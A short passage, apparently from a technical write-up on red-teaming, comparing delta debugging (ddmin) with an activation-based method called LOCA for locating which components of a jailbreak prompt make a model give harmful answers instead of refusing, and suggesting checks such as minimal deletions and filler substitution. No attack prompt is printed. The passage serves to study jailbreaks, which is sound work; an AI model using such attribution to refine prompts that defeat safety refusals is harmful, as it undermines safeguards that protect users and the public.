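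The two methods could disagree even if both work perfectly. In the earlier six-component example, where components 2 and 5 can replace each other, ddmin discards component 5, but LOCA may have to counteract both in the full prompt to end the failure. A tester can make the comparison fairer by comparing LOCA's changes with the smallest set of *deletions* that makes the model refuse, or by also running LOCA on the reduced prompt. If the two methods still identify different text, the tester can replace LOCA's tokens with neutral filler in the full prompt and sample the replies again. If the model still gives harmful answers, it didn't need those words, even if their activations strongly affected the first token.
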